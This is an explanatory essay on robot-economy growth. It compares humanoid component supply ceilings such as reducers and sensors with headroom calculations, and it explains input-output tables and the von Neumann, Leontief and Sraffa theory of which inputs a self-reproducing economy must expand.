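# Must a robot economy reproduce every input it uses, or only the scarce ones?

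## The question and the ideas it rests on

A robot economy is a set of robots, computers, factories, mines and power plants that can produce more of itself without human labour. None exists yet. Forecasters study the idea because robots that build robots could make industrial growth compound, which it cannot do while every new factory needs new workers. But a robot needs parts, the parts need materials and machines, and the machines need power and parts of their own. Some forecasters look for the few scarce inputs and ask how fast their supply can grow. Others count the whole supply chain, down to the mines. The choice between these methods depends on whether a robot economy must reproduce every input it uses in order to grow, or only the scarce ones.

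### One joint and everything behind it

In the knee of a humanoid robot, engineers put a gearbox, or reducer, between the electric motor and the joint. The motor spins fast but with little turning force. The gearbox lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid.

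The gearbox needs steel, bearings, and machines that cut and finish its teeth to within micrometres. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots*, a machine-tool maker's sales page, describes a sequence of turning, milling and grinding. The grinding machines in turn need gearboxes. Nabtesco's *Machine tool construction*, a gearbox manufacturer's product page, lists grinding machines and lathes among the uses of the company's gears.

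A product's dependency graph is the network of all the inputs it needs, the inputs those inputs need, and so on, including the machines that make them. Each product is a point, with an arrow running to it from each of its inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a condensed example in which steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. A steelworks is itself a factory full of machinery, so the arrows form loops. The complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, quoted in Econlib's *The Supply Web*, objects to the phrase "supply chain" for this reason and describes production as "more like a tangled web".

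Existing grinding machines can finish the gearboxes for new ones, so a loop of this kind is not a paradox. The important quantity is the share of output that has to go back into the loop. Suppose a grinding machine contains five gearboxes and finishes 10,000 a year. It can finish replacements for its own gearboxes in an afternoon, but that does not replace its cast-iron bed, its spindle, its controller or the electricity it uses, each of which has loops of its own.

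No single robot needs to make all of its own inputs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how robots might produce more robots, describes an array of machines in a set of factories. Each machine makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the array as a whole can copy itself.

### Materials that go in and machines that stay

The steel in a gearbox leaves the factory with the gearbox, while the grinding machine stays and is used on the next one. Economists call the steel an intermediate input and the machine capital, and growth affects the two very differently.

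Suppose an industry makes a million gearboxes a year on 100 grinding machines, five of which wear out each year. While output is steady, the industry buys five new machines a year. To double output within a year, it needs 100 additional machines and five replacements, which is 21 times its usual order. Its steel purchases at most double. These numbers are again invented, but any long-lived machine gives the same pattern. An input can therefore seem plentiful at today's pace but become scarce when buyers want to grow quickly, even if the finished robots contain none of it.

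### Terms for scarcity and growth

An input is binding when its supply limits total output at a given moment, so that a little more of it would allow more output. If a robot maker has motors and batteries in the warehouse but no reducers, reducers are the binding input. Denain and Rivière use the word in this sense when they ask which component would run out first.

An input's supply is inelastic if it rises little, or only after a long delay, when buyers offer more money. For example, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, almost all cobalt comes as a by-product of copper and nickel mining, so a higher cobalt price does not by itself bring much more cobalt. An input holds growth back for years only if it is both binding and inelastic. There may be more than enough of an inelastic input for now, and manufacturers may be able to relieve a shortage of a binding one by building new plants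 quickly.

Spare capacity is the output that existing plants could add, or that other buyers could give up, without anyone building a new plant. A second shift at a bearing factory increases the supply of bearings. If a robot maker instead outbids car makers for bearings, the supply stays the same and fewer cars are made. Estimates that treat the world's entire output of a component as available to robots rely on other buyers giving up their share.

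The doubling time is how long a stated quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g*, it equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by *g*, so a quantity growing at 0.35 per year doubles about every two years. In balanced growth, every required sector expands at the same rate, so the proportions between sectors stay fixed. For example, if making a million gearboxes a year takes 100 grinding machines, making two million takes 200.

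### What exactly doubles?

The word "stated" in that definition matters because published forecasts give doubling times for different quantities. Forethought's is for the number of robots and other physical-work machines in the world. Denain and Rivière use the number of robots made per year. Binder uses total physical output, meaning everything that mines, power plants and factories produce.

Robot production and the robot population can grow at very different rates. A factory that makes 100,000 robots every year has no growth in output, yet the robot population doubles during its second year, doubles again over the next two years, and then takes four years to double again. The present is closer to the opposite case. Denain and Rivière put humanoid production at about 16,000 in 2025 and doubling every six months, but the base is so small that this growth makes no visible difference to the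 world's output of steel or electricity.

In balanced growth, robots, robot production and total output all grow at the same rate, so confusing their growth rates does no harm until we consider the period before balanced growth is reached. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the move from today's industry to a robot economy and finds no single moment at which "the economy doubles", because sectors grow at very different speeds. A short doubling time for robots is therefore weak evidence about the doubling time of everything else.

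Binder (2026) deliberately leaves GDP out of *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that machines that make more machines would disrupt the prices that any conversion into GDP relies on.

### What an input-output table records

Nobody has drawn the full dependency graph of an industrial economy, which has millions of products. The closest substitute is the input-output table, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Government statisticians ask businesses what they buy and from whom, then add up the answers by industry. BEA's *Input-Output Accounts* (2021), a leaflet from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, describes the result as "who sells what to whom".

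In the version that matters most here, the use table, each row is a product and each column is a buyer. Reading along a row shows where the product went. Streitwieser (2011), in *Measuring the Nation's Economy*, a primer for new users of the accounts, works through the American row for computers and electronic products in 2009:

| Buyer or use | Billions of dollars |
|---|---:|
| Inputs to manufacturing | 103.8 |
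| Inputs to services | 62.7 |
| Inputs to government | 35.4 |
| Inputs to agriculture, mining and construction | 3.4 |
| Private fixed investment | 150.6 |
| Household consumption | 63.5 |
| Government consumption and investment | 59.6 |
| Change in inventories | −7.9 |
| Exports minus imports | −139.5 |
| Total US output of the product (rounded) | 331.7 |

The top four lines are intermediate inputs, such as chips that go into cars. Of the $103.8 billion that went to manufacturers, $43.8 billion went to the computer and electronics industry itself, so that single entry contains one of the graph's loops. The trade line is negative because the total covers only American production, and the country imported more electronics than it exported.

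Each column of the use table lists what one industry buys, which is why statisticians also call it a "recipe" matrix. For each $1 billion of output in 2009, the computer and electronics industry directly bought $16 million of primary metals. BEA's requirements tables also count the purchases made by an industry's suppliers, by their suppliers, and so on. Streitwieser gives a total of $45 million of primary metals for each $1 billion of computers and electronics that reached final users, nearly three times the direct figure.

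Even that larger figure leaves out the machines. Equipment that businesses buy and keep appears in the table as private fixed investment, a single entry of $150.6 billion in the row above, with no indication of which industry installed it. BEA's Fixed Assets tables do record the value of the equipment and structures that each industry holds, broken down into some 60 types, from trucks to metalworking machinery. Binder matches each type to the industry that makes it. For each pair of industries, he then knows how much of the seller's product the buyer uses up per dollar of output and how much of it the buyer must hold as equipment and structures. Depreciation rates give the share replaced each year, typically 10 to 20 percent of equipment and 2 to 4 percent of structures.

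Input-output tables can be too coarse to reveal a scarce input. BEA's *Guide to Interactive Industry Input-Output Accounts Tables* lists four levels of detail, from 15 industry groups to 402. Even the 402-group tables combine a robot's precision reducers with many other gears, so the group's average can hide a shortage of reducers. Binder acknowledges in a reply to a reader that a chip bottleneck could be hidden within a larger sector. A robot's parts list is detailed enough to show the reducer, but it leaves out the grinding machine used to make it.

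### The two arguments

The case for expanding only a few inputs, which can go by the name of the scarce-inputs argument, runs as follows.

1. At any moment the scarcest required input limits the output of the robot economy.
2. Most other inputs have large spare capacity compared with what robots use.
3. So fast growth requires expanding only the scarce inputs.

The reply, the all-inputs argument, starts from the same spare capacity.

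1. The spare capacity of every input is finite.
2. Repeated doubling multiplies the need for every required input without limit.
3. So every required input must expand in the end.

Both positions are reconstructions, and few authors defend either in such a simple form. Denain and Rivière's method is close to the scarce-inputs position, since they look for the component that runs out first, but they consider only the next few years and mostly set aside robots that build robots. Binder's growth-rate calculation is close to the other position because it assumes balanced growth. But he does not claim that everything the present economy makes has to grow, and his fastest-growing economy makes a lot of machinery and metals and relatively few consumer goods.

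Each argument also relies on an unstated assumption. The scarce-inputs argument assumes spare capacity at every earlier stage of the supply chain. New reducer plants take steel, buildings and grinding machines, so if grinding machines are in short supply, they are scarce inputs too. The all-inputs argument assumes that required inputs stay required. The robot economy can grow without making more of an input if engineers can replace it or if the economy can keep buying it from outside.

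The two conclusions contradict each other only if they are about the same period. Suppose robot makers use one-thousandth of the world's bearings, and world output of bearings stays flat. After their demand doubles nine times, they use just over half, and after the tenth doubling they need more bearings than the world makes. If demand doubles every year, it is true both that bearings need no new factories for the next five years and that they will need them within ten.

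People can easily talk past each other on this question because they have different sets of inputs in mind. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a manufacturing engineer, argues that automated mining and manufacturing could grow as a nearly self-contained part of the economy, without matching growth in medicine or law. A commenter replies that almost everything lies within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a self-sufficient part would have to be as large as a big country's economy. The engineer accepts that it would be very big, but far smaller than today's economy. Neither thinks robots could multiply for long without more steel, but they disagree about how many other inputs the robot economy would also have to reproduce.

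The two sides still disagree when they consider the same inputs over the same period. They can't both be right, for example, about whether electricity supply must expand during the first five years. The answer depends on how much spare generating capacity there is and how fast robot industry would use it up.

If a robot economy only has to expand its production of reducers and a few other parts, its doubling time depends on how quickly it can build more of the plants that make them. If it must also expand its steelworks, mines and power stations, the doubling time is longer, because it also depends on the time and capital needed to build those.

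## Scarce inputs and spare capacity

The scarce-inputs argument is at its strongest when a robot needs its parts in fixed proportions. Suppose every humanoid takes six planetary reducers, the type that engineers put in heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and no designer can make do with five. To find how many robots the world can build in a year, divide the supply of each input by the amount that one robot needs, and take the smallest answer:

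robots per year = min (*S*₁/*a*₁, *S*₂/*a*₂, …, *S*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

If the yearly supply of an input is *S* and each robot uses an amount *a*, there is enough of that input for *S*/*a* robots a year. At six per humanoid, 3 million planetary reducers are enough for 500,000 humanoids. Even if there are enough cameras for a billion humanoids, the world can still build only 500,000, and a new camera factory would not increase that number.

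The shadow price of an input is the extra output that one more unit of it would allow while the supply of everything else stays the same. If only planetary reducers are short, one more of them has a shadow price of a sixth of a robot. A camera has a shadow price of zero, because robot makers already have cameras to spare. A camera still has a market price, since its maker had to pay for glass, chips and wages.

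Two inputs can run out together. Elbows commonly use cycloidal reducers, and the world makes about 2 million of these a year. Each humanoid needs four, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, the same number that the supply of planetary reducers allows. One more planetary reducer would then add no output, because there would be no cycloidal reducer to go with it, but losing one would reduce output by a sixth of a robot. Building one more humanoid would take six more planetary reducers and four more cycloidal ones.

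In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who works on the economics of advanced AI, uses arithmetic as an example of an input of which an extra unit adds very little value. People once did arithmetic for a living. Computers now do billions of times as much of it, but the value of that work has not risen to billions of times the old wages, because the other inputs it is used with did not grow as much.

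So someone who wants more robots next year should build reducer plants if reducers are short. Money spent on camera plants is wasted until the reducer shortage ends. People who think a robot economy must reproduce every input have no reason to dispute this, since it follows from the arithmetic. It is still unclear how many inputs are short at once and how long the others stay plentiful.

### Which parts run out first

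Denain and Rivière apply the smallest-ratio rule to the parts of a real robot. They collected figures for the world's yearly output of each major component, then divided each figure by the number of that component in a humanoid of low to medium quality. Each result is the maximum number of humanoids the world could make in a year if every unit of that component went into humanoids and nothing else were scarce.

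The table compares their ceilings with the 2025 output of roughly 16,000 humanoids. The number of doublings from current output to the ceiling is log₂(ceiling / current output). The last column shows how much each component's supply would have to grow to build five million humanoids a year.

| Component | Ceiling (humanoids a year) | Doublings from 16,000 | Supply needed for 5 million a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
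| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 | 10 times today's |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 | 10 times |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 6.0 | 5 times |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 6.3 | 4 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 6.3 | 4 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 times |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 each | 7.3 | 2 times |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7.9 | 1.3 times |
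| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 8.2 | 1.1 times |
| Cameras | over 1 billion | about 16 | no increase |

The camera figure follows from Denain and Rivière's remark that a million humanoids would take less than 0.1 percent of the seven billion cameras made each year. The supply of bearings, batteries, wiring and motion-sensing chips also far exceeds what the robots would need, and Denain and Rivière conclude that most components would not limit production. Reducers come closest to being a limit.

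That is a fair reading for the next few years, but if output grew quickly, other components would become scarce soon after the first. Little more than three doublings of humanoid output separate the first reducer shortage from the shortage of servo motors. If output doubled every six months and no component supplier expanded, every component in the table except cameras would become scarce within about 19 months of the first. At one million humanoids a year, manufacturers need a larger supply of only two components, but at five million they need a larger supply of ten. These counts exclude the inputs that the component factories themselves require.

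Denain and Rivière warn that public data on several of these components is limited and that their figures for servo motors, roller screws, torque sensors and encoders are probably too low. Better data might raise some of those ceilings by a doubling or two.

### How far reducer supply could rise

Precision reducers are hard to make, but much easier than chips. Denain and Rivière point out that reducer tolerances are in micrometres, while chipmakers work in nanometres, and that a reducer plant needs no clean room. Chinese manufacturers, located close to their suppliers and customers, are already expanding on thin margins. If demand doesn't jump suddenly, Denain and Rivière consider a doubling of reducer output by 2028 and a fourfold rise by 2030 to be reasonable minimums, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10- to 30-fold rise is plausible if robots suddenly become useful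 for most manual work, enough for 5 to 15 million.

Their production forecast assumes such a demand shock at the end of 2027. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only with unusual luck. They first estimated 10 to 30 million, based on historical surges in output such as American and Soviet tank production in the Second World War, but lowered that range after looking at reducers and factory construction. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

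Even the middle of that forecast would require increased production of other components as well as reducers. By the ceilings in the table, making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year would require four to twelve times today's output of torque sensors and up to three times that of servo motors. Meeting the forecast would therefore mean expanding about ten component industries together, with reducers expanding most.

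聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC expects more than 750,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2030, about 50% more than it previously forecast. Today's supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers cannot support that many robots unless designers use fewer reducers in each one.

### The supply that humanoids can actually get

Denain and Rivière acknowledge that other buyers will keep part of each component's supply. If humanoid makers can obtain only half of the world's output of a component, they lose one doubling. If they can obtain only a tenth, they lose 3.3 of the five doublings that the supply of reducers seemed to allow.

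Makers of other robots are among those buyers. The ceilings for quadrupeds, the four-legged robots that companies use for inspection and security, imply that each one uses four planetary reducers. The roughly 81,000 quadrupeds built in 2025 would therefore have needed about 324,000 planetary reducers. The humanoids built that year would have needed fewer than 100,000.

More dexterous hands could use up the spare capacity even faster. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid has fairly simple hands, and they estimate that very dexterous ones could triple the need for reducers, which would lower the ceiling to about 167,000 humanoids a year. They estimate that Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motor-driven joints) per hand. McKinsey's survey of the same components, *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, appears to count 50 for both hands together, plus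 28 in the body. On either count, the hands have more actuators than the rest of the robot. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing plants may not be able to switch to making them. But warehouse work may not need such hands, and Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers.

Humanoid production has also grown since 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects shipments of more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the firm's later data, gives more than 16,000 for the third quarter, as many as in all of 2025. At that quarterly pace, production is three doublings away from the old reducer ceiling. Reducer output has probably grown too, so the ceiling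 should be somewhat further away.

However, low output of a component may simply mean that few people have wanted it. McKinsey describes suppliers who won't build dedicated production lines for humanoid parts because orders are too small, and the lack of those lines keeps the robots expensive. A ceiling measures the size of today's industry, which is poor evidence of how hard it is to expand. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary people run the expansion, although they expect that capable humanoids could speed up factory construction and component production once the first few waves of robots are at work.

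### How long headroom lasts

Counting doublings treats the supply of an input as fixed. To allow for growth in supply, let *H* be the headroom, the supply of the input that robot makers could obtain divided by the amount they use now. Suppose robot output grows at a continuous rate *g* and the supply of the input at a rate *r*. After *t* years, robot makers need e^(*gt*) times as much of the input as they do today, and the supply is e^(*rt*) times as large. The input becomes binding when the growth in need relative to supply has used up the headroom, which is when e^((*g* − *r*)*t*) = *H*. Taking logarithms gives

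*t* = ln *H* / (*g* − *r*)

If *r* is at least as large as *g*, the input never becomes binding.

For reducers, *H* was close to 30 in 2025. If *H* = 30, robot output doubles every six months (*g* = 0.693/0.5 = 1.386), and reducer supply grows by 25 percent a year (*r* = ln 1.25 = 0.223), then *t* = 3.40/1.163, or about 2.9 years. By that time robot output has grown 58-fold. After that, unless reducer production speeds up, robot output can grow only as fast as reducer supply, and its doubling time rises from six months to 3.1 years.

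Errors in *H* affect the example fairly little. Doubling the headroom from 30 to 60 postpones the shortage by about seven months, and a tenfold error moves it by two years. The input's growth rate, *r*, matters much more because it determines how fast robot output can grow after the shortage begins. If reducer makers doubled their output every year, the shortage would arrive after 4.9 years instead of 2.9, and robot output would then double every year. A defence of fast growth based on the scarce-inputs argument therefore depends more on a high *r* for the scarce inputs than on a large stock of spare capacity in them.

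Estimates of *r* for reducers vary widely. Denain and Rivière's lower bound, a fourfold rise over about five years, works out at 32 percent a year, and a 30-fold rise at 97 percent. Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites a consultancy's forecast that shipments of strain-wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, for robots in China will grow from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, or 72.4 percent a year. At that rate, with *H* = 30 as before, the shortage would come after about four years, and robot output would then double every 15 months. But shipments depend on demand for robots as well as on how many reducers the plants could make.

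One faster case is American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, whose output multiplied by 4.65 a year, according to Denain and Rivière's figures. An input growing that fast would keep ahead of robots that double every six months. But the United States started from almost nothing and needed four years to build the industry.

The formula also helps with a disagreement about which reducer is scarcest. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for strain-wave reducers is twice as high as for cycloidal ones. McKinsey considers the strain-wave type the greater risk because it needs tighter tolerances, has fewer suppliers, and requires expensive tooling and long qualification tests to expand production. Both assessments can be right. Suppose cycloidal reducers have a headroom of 31 and their supply grows by 60 percent a year, while strain-wave reducers have a headroom of 62 and their supply grows by 10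 percent. If robots double every six months, strain-wave reducers run short after 3.2 years and cycloidal ones after 3.8. These growth rates are invented, but they show that the order in which inputs become scarce depends on how fast their supply grows as well as on today's ceilings.

By the same reasoning, it makes sense that McKinsey considers roller screws an even more acute risk. Their ceiling is three times that of planetary reducers, but few companies make them and lead times are long. Shah, in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps*, quotes a J.P. Morgan list of "a few binding bottlenecks": hands, actuators, the robot's "brain" and production capacity. The list looks short only because its entries are broad. An actuator can contain a motor, a reducer, an encoder and a torque sensor, which would take up four or more rows in a parts count.

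Manufacturers can also raise *r* by changing how they make a part. In *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*, 张 (2026) reports that the head of the parts maker Schaeffler in China says his company now stamps a reducer component that most other manufacturers machine. Stamping is usually much faster in large volumes. He added that workers still fasten a single robot joint with dozens of bolts, which leaves plenty of slow work to remove.

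### People as the scarce input

Binder makes the same form of argument about human labour. Suppose machines can do nineteen tasks out of twenty. The workers they replace can all move to the remaining task, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. That is a headroom of 20, or 4.3 doublings. The human workforce barely grows, so *r* is close to zero, and an economy that doubled every year would use up the headroom in a little over four years.

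The estimate assumes that "one task in twenty" means a twentieth of working hours, and that the freed workers can do the remaining task. The second assumption is doubtful if the task takes ten years of training. Even if only half of the freed workers can switch, output can still grow about tenfold, roughly one doubling less than if all of them could. If only a tenth can, output grows not quite threefold, and labour runs short after a year and a half if output doubles every year.

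Shulman reasons similarly in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He supposes that physical hand motions make up about a tenth of the work in a rich country today. If AI took over the thinking, employers could move people from desks to manual work and increase the supply of hands about tenfold. An untrained worker could wear a headset and follow instructions from an AI that sees what the worker sees. Shulman sees this as a way to build the first large waves of robots, after which human hands would no longer matter much.

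Once the freed workers are all busy, further growth depends on whether automation has advanced. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. The economists Jones and Tonetti consider the case in which they haven't. In their model, tasks complement one another and the weakest links constrain output. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving rapidly at the tasks they already do. The twentyfold increase is large but happens only once, and further growth requires progress on the last tasks themselves.

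### Converting the car industry

The largest reserve of capacity Shulman considers is the car industry. By his figures, it makes more than 60 million cars a year, while companies make a few hundred thousand industrial robots. He estimates that converted car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year if they produced the same mass of machinery as they do now. At about 1.5 tonnes per car, his estimate implies roughly 90 kilograms per robot.

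Measured by mass, then, humanoid production has room for 16 doublings from its 2025 level. But production is limited by the input with the least capacity relative to need, and mass is far from being that input. A billion humanoids with six planetary reducers each would need six billion reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes. Car factories can supply floor space, presses, wiring and many workers who know how to assemble machines. They also cut a lot of gears, and some of their machine shops could presumably learn to make reducers, but they would need new tooling and have to meet new tolerances.

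Shulman acknowledges that hands are probably the scarcest part of a robot. He says manufacturers make them in very small runs, partly because nobody has had the software to use them well. As a precedent for converting factories, he cites American industry in the Second World War, where conversion took several years even though the whole economy supported it. He expects AI management to do better.

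He also relies on conversion only at the start. He then asks how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set of equal size once the first robots are at work. This includes everything in the set, whether plentiful or scarce.

Binder's model of the transition suggests that the next shortages will be in energy and raw materials, and he concludes that making robots is a minor constraint by comparison. However, the model could not detect a shortage of reducers, because it prices each robot at $30,000 without separating them out. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, he finds his projected robot numbers broadly similar to Denain and Rivière's forecast. This is a loose check, because his figure of 20 million robots around the fourth year is a total population and theirs is annual production.

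The sizes of the industries make that plausible. According to Global Times, China's market for strain-wave reducers was worth about $570 million in 2025. An industry that small could grow thirtyfold and still use only a tiny share of the world's steel and electricity. The power industry has no much larger industry to draw on in this way.

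## Which inputs must grow when growth continues

If makers of reducers and other scarce parts expanded as fast as robot makers wanted, robot makers would still take more steel, power and floor space each year from industries that had not grown. Those industries can spare only a limited amount, and the all-inputs argument is about what has to grow once they reach that limit. Economists and mathematicians worked out most of the theory between the 1930s and the 1960s, for economies in general.

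### Goods made from other goods

In 1932 John von Neumann gave a talk at Princeton about an economy whose industries make goods out of one another's goods. The English translation of his paper, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes everything the economy can do as a list of processes, each of which turns one bundle of goods into another over one period. A grinding machine goes into a process and comes out a little more worn, and von Neumann treats each stage of wear as a different good. He splits a process that takes several periods into one-period stages, with half-finished products in between. The model can therefore cover wear and slow construction without extra mathematics.

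The good with the lowest ratio of total output to total input limits how fast such an economy can expand. If the economy makes 1.2 times as much steel as it took in and 1.5 times as much concrete, it can run every process at 1.2 times the scale in the next period, but no more, because the steel would run out. The smallest ratio also set the limit when Denain and Rivière divided component supplies by the needs of a humanoid, but von Neumann does not take the supplies as fixed. A planner can raise the steel ratio and lower the concrete one by running the steel processes more and the concrete processes less. The greatest expansion factor is the highest value that the smallest ratio can reach over all possible mixtures of processes.

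At the best mixture, some goods may have a ratio above the smallest. A sawmill, for example, can't avoid making sawdust and may make more than anyone uses. In von Neumann's model, such a good has a price of zero. He proved that a best mixture always exists and that its expansion factor equals the interest factor (one plus the interest rate). The factor can be less than 1, which means the economy uses up more than it makes and shrinks.

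Von Neumann assumed constant returns to scale, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. He also assumed that producers can expand natural factors of production, "including labour", without limit, and that all income above the workers' necessities is reinvested in production. Robots would make the assumption about labour roughly true, since factories could produce more workers, but they would not make it any truer for land.

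### The growth equation

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a simpler version that fits the input-output tables. Each industry makes one product by one recipe. In balanced growth, with no household consumption and no foreign trade, the output of every product has to cover three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

- *x* is the list of yearly outputs, with one number for each product.
- *A* is a table of materials. Its entry for steel and cars is the amount of steel that goes into one car, so *Ax* is the total that industry uses up as materials.
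- *B* is a table of stocks. Its entry for presses and cars is the number of presses a plant must have in place to make one car a year.
- *D* is a table of replacements: how much of that stock wears out each year, again for each unit of yearly output.
- *g* is the growth rate. An industry that grows at *g* has to add *g* times its present stock every year, so *gBx* is the total amount of new capital.

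Wassily Leontief's early system had no table like *B*. HET Website's *The Closed Leontief System* lists, among the system's assumptions, that production uses up all its inputs. *B* is the most important table for growth because machines and buildings take time to accumulate.

Even with no growth and no machines to replace, an economy can fail to support itself. *Linear Model*, a set of lecture notes (Nermuth, 2023), gives two sets of recipes for a pair of unnamed goods, called presses and bolts here. In the first set, making a press uses up 0.2 presses and 7 bolts, and making a bolt uses up 0.1 presses. Each new press therefore uses up 0.9 presses in all, 0.2 directly and 0.7 through the bolts, which leaves a surplus of 0.1. In the second set, a press takes 0.1 presses and 5 bolts, and a bolt takes 0.2 presses. Each new press then uses up 1.1 presses, so the economy cannot support itself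 at any scale. Nermuth calls a technology productive if it can leave a surplus of every good.

If the recipes leave a surplus after replacement, the economy can grow. When *g* is low, output more than covers the three uses. As *g* rises, investment takes more of the surplus, until it takes all of it at the von Neumann growth rate. This is the fastest balanced growth that the recipes allow when all output goes back into production.

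To find it, move the materials and replacements to the left side of the equation, which gives (*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *gBx*, where *I* is the table that leaves *x* unchanged. Then divide through by the bracket in the matrix sense:

*Mx* = (1/*g*)*x*, where *M* = (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*

*M* gives the total production, at every earlier stage of the supply chain, needed to provide the stock behind one unit of yearly output. On the balanced path, multiplying the list of outputs by *M* gives the same list scaled by a single number, 1/*g*, which is called an eigenvalue of *M*. A table with hundreds of rows has hundreds of eigenvalues, but most belong to lists with negative outputs, which are impossible. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue of a table without negative entries belongs to a list without negative outputs. If every product also needs every other one, directly or indirectly,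 every output on that list is above zero and no other eigenvalue has a list without negative outputs, so there is only one balanced growth rate and one set of proportions.

The eigenvalue is a length of time, because *B* compares a stock with a yearly flow. It is how long the whole system takes to produce as much as went into building it.

### Two goods

Take an economy with only machines and structures. Nothing wears out, and neither product uses up any materials.

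| To make one a year | Machines in place | Structures in place |
|---|---:|---:|
| Machine | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Structure | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the economy makes *m* machines and *s* structures a year, balanced growth requires

*m* = *g*(0.4*m* + 0.6*s*) and *s* = *g*(0.6*m* + 0.4*s*)

Adding the two equations gives *m* + *s* = *g*(*m* + *s*), so *g* = 1 per year, and the economy doubles every 0.69 years. With *g* = 1, the equations also require *m* = *s*.

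No other mixture can sustain faster growth. To see why, suppose a machine and a structure have the same price. A plant that makes one machine a year contains capital worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which equals one year of its output. The same is true of a plant that makes one structure a year. Even if the owners reinvest everything, the total value of the capital can grow at a rate of no more than 1 per year, whatever they build. The same argument works for hundreds of products at the prices von Neumann's model assigns.

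If we count only the machines needed to make machines, the equation shrinks to *m* = *g* × 0.4*m*, which gives *g* = 2.5 per year and a doubling time of 0.28 years. This growth rate is too high because it assumes buildings appear as machine makers need them.

Suppose the economy starts with one machine and one structure, enough to make one of each per year, and its planner decides to make only machines. Each machine made per year needs 0.6 structures, so one structure is enough for 1.67 machines a year. Machine output can rise by two-thirds immediately, because machine makers take over the floor space that structure makers were using. After that, the economy keeps making machines, but annual output can't rise further because there is no floor space in which to use the additional machines.

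The same error occurs in tables of any size. Omitting a required input from *M* can lower the largest eigenvalue but never raise it. A growth rate calculated from only part of the chain is therefore an upper limit on the sustainable rate, if the figures for that part are right.

Wear and material use slow growth in the example. If 10 percent of machines and 3 percent of structures wear out each year, growth falls from 1 to about 0.94 per year. If a fifth of each product's output is also used as material to make more of that product, growth falls to about 0.74 per year, and the doubling time rises to 0.94 years.

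### A statue and a seal

The economy with two goods could also make statues. Making one a year takes 0.5 machines and 0.5 structures, and no industry uses statues as an input. The von Neumann growth rate is still 1 per year, which the economy reaches when it makes no statues. If it made the same number of statues every year, they would take up a shrinking share of the machines, and growth would approach 1 per year.

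If people insisted on a new statue for every new machine, growth would fall to 0.67 per year and the doubling time would rise to about a year. The owners may be happy to accept slower growth, but the statues are consumption, and making more machines doesn't require more of them.

The next example replaces the statue with a small rubber seal. Every machine and every structure contains one, and making one seal a year takes a ten-thousandth of a machine and a ten-thousandth of a structure. Including seals lowers the growth rate from 1 to 0.9998 per year, which lengthens the doubling time by a little over an hour. If engineers found a way to do without seals, growth would barely speed up.

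Suppose instead that engineers can't do without seals, and that seal makers can supply at most 16 times what the economy uses now. If that maximum doesn't grow, the economy reaches it after ln 16 = 2.8 years, or four doublings, by the headroom formula. Output of machines and structures then stops growing, even though the owners would spend a hundred times as much on seals. So an input's tiny share of cost is no evidence that the economy can skip reproducing it, although it is good evidence that reproducing it will be cheap.

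### Basic and non-basic goods

The economist Piero Sraffa drew this distinction in 1960 in *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities*. *Basic and Non-Basic Products* (Roncaglia 2009), a chapter on Sraffa's work, describes basic products as those that enter, directly or indirectly, into every production process. All others are non-basic. In the example, machines, structures and seals are basic, and statues are not.

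Sraffa studied prices and profits. *Ch. 2. Production with a Surplus* (2013), a set of reading notes on his book, explains that the price of a non-basic good just reflects what its makers have to pay. The price of a basic good also depends on how other basic industries use it. Growth and interest are equal in von Neumann's model, so a similar distinction applies to growth. A better way of carving statues makes statues cheaper without changing the von Neumann growth rate, but a better way of making seals speeds up everything, even if only by minutes.

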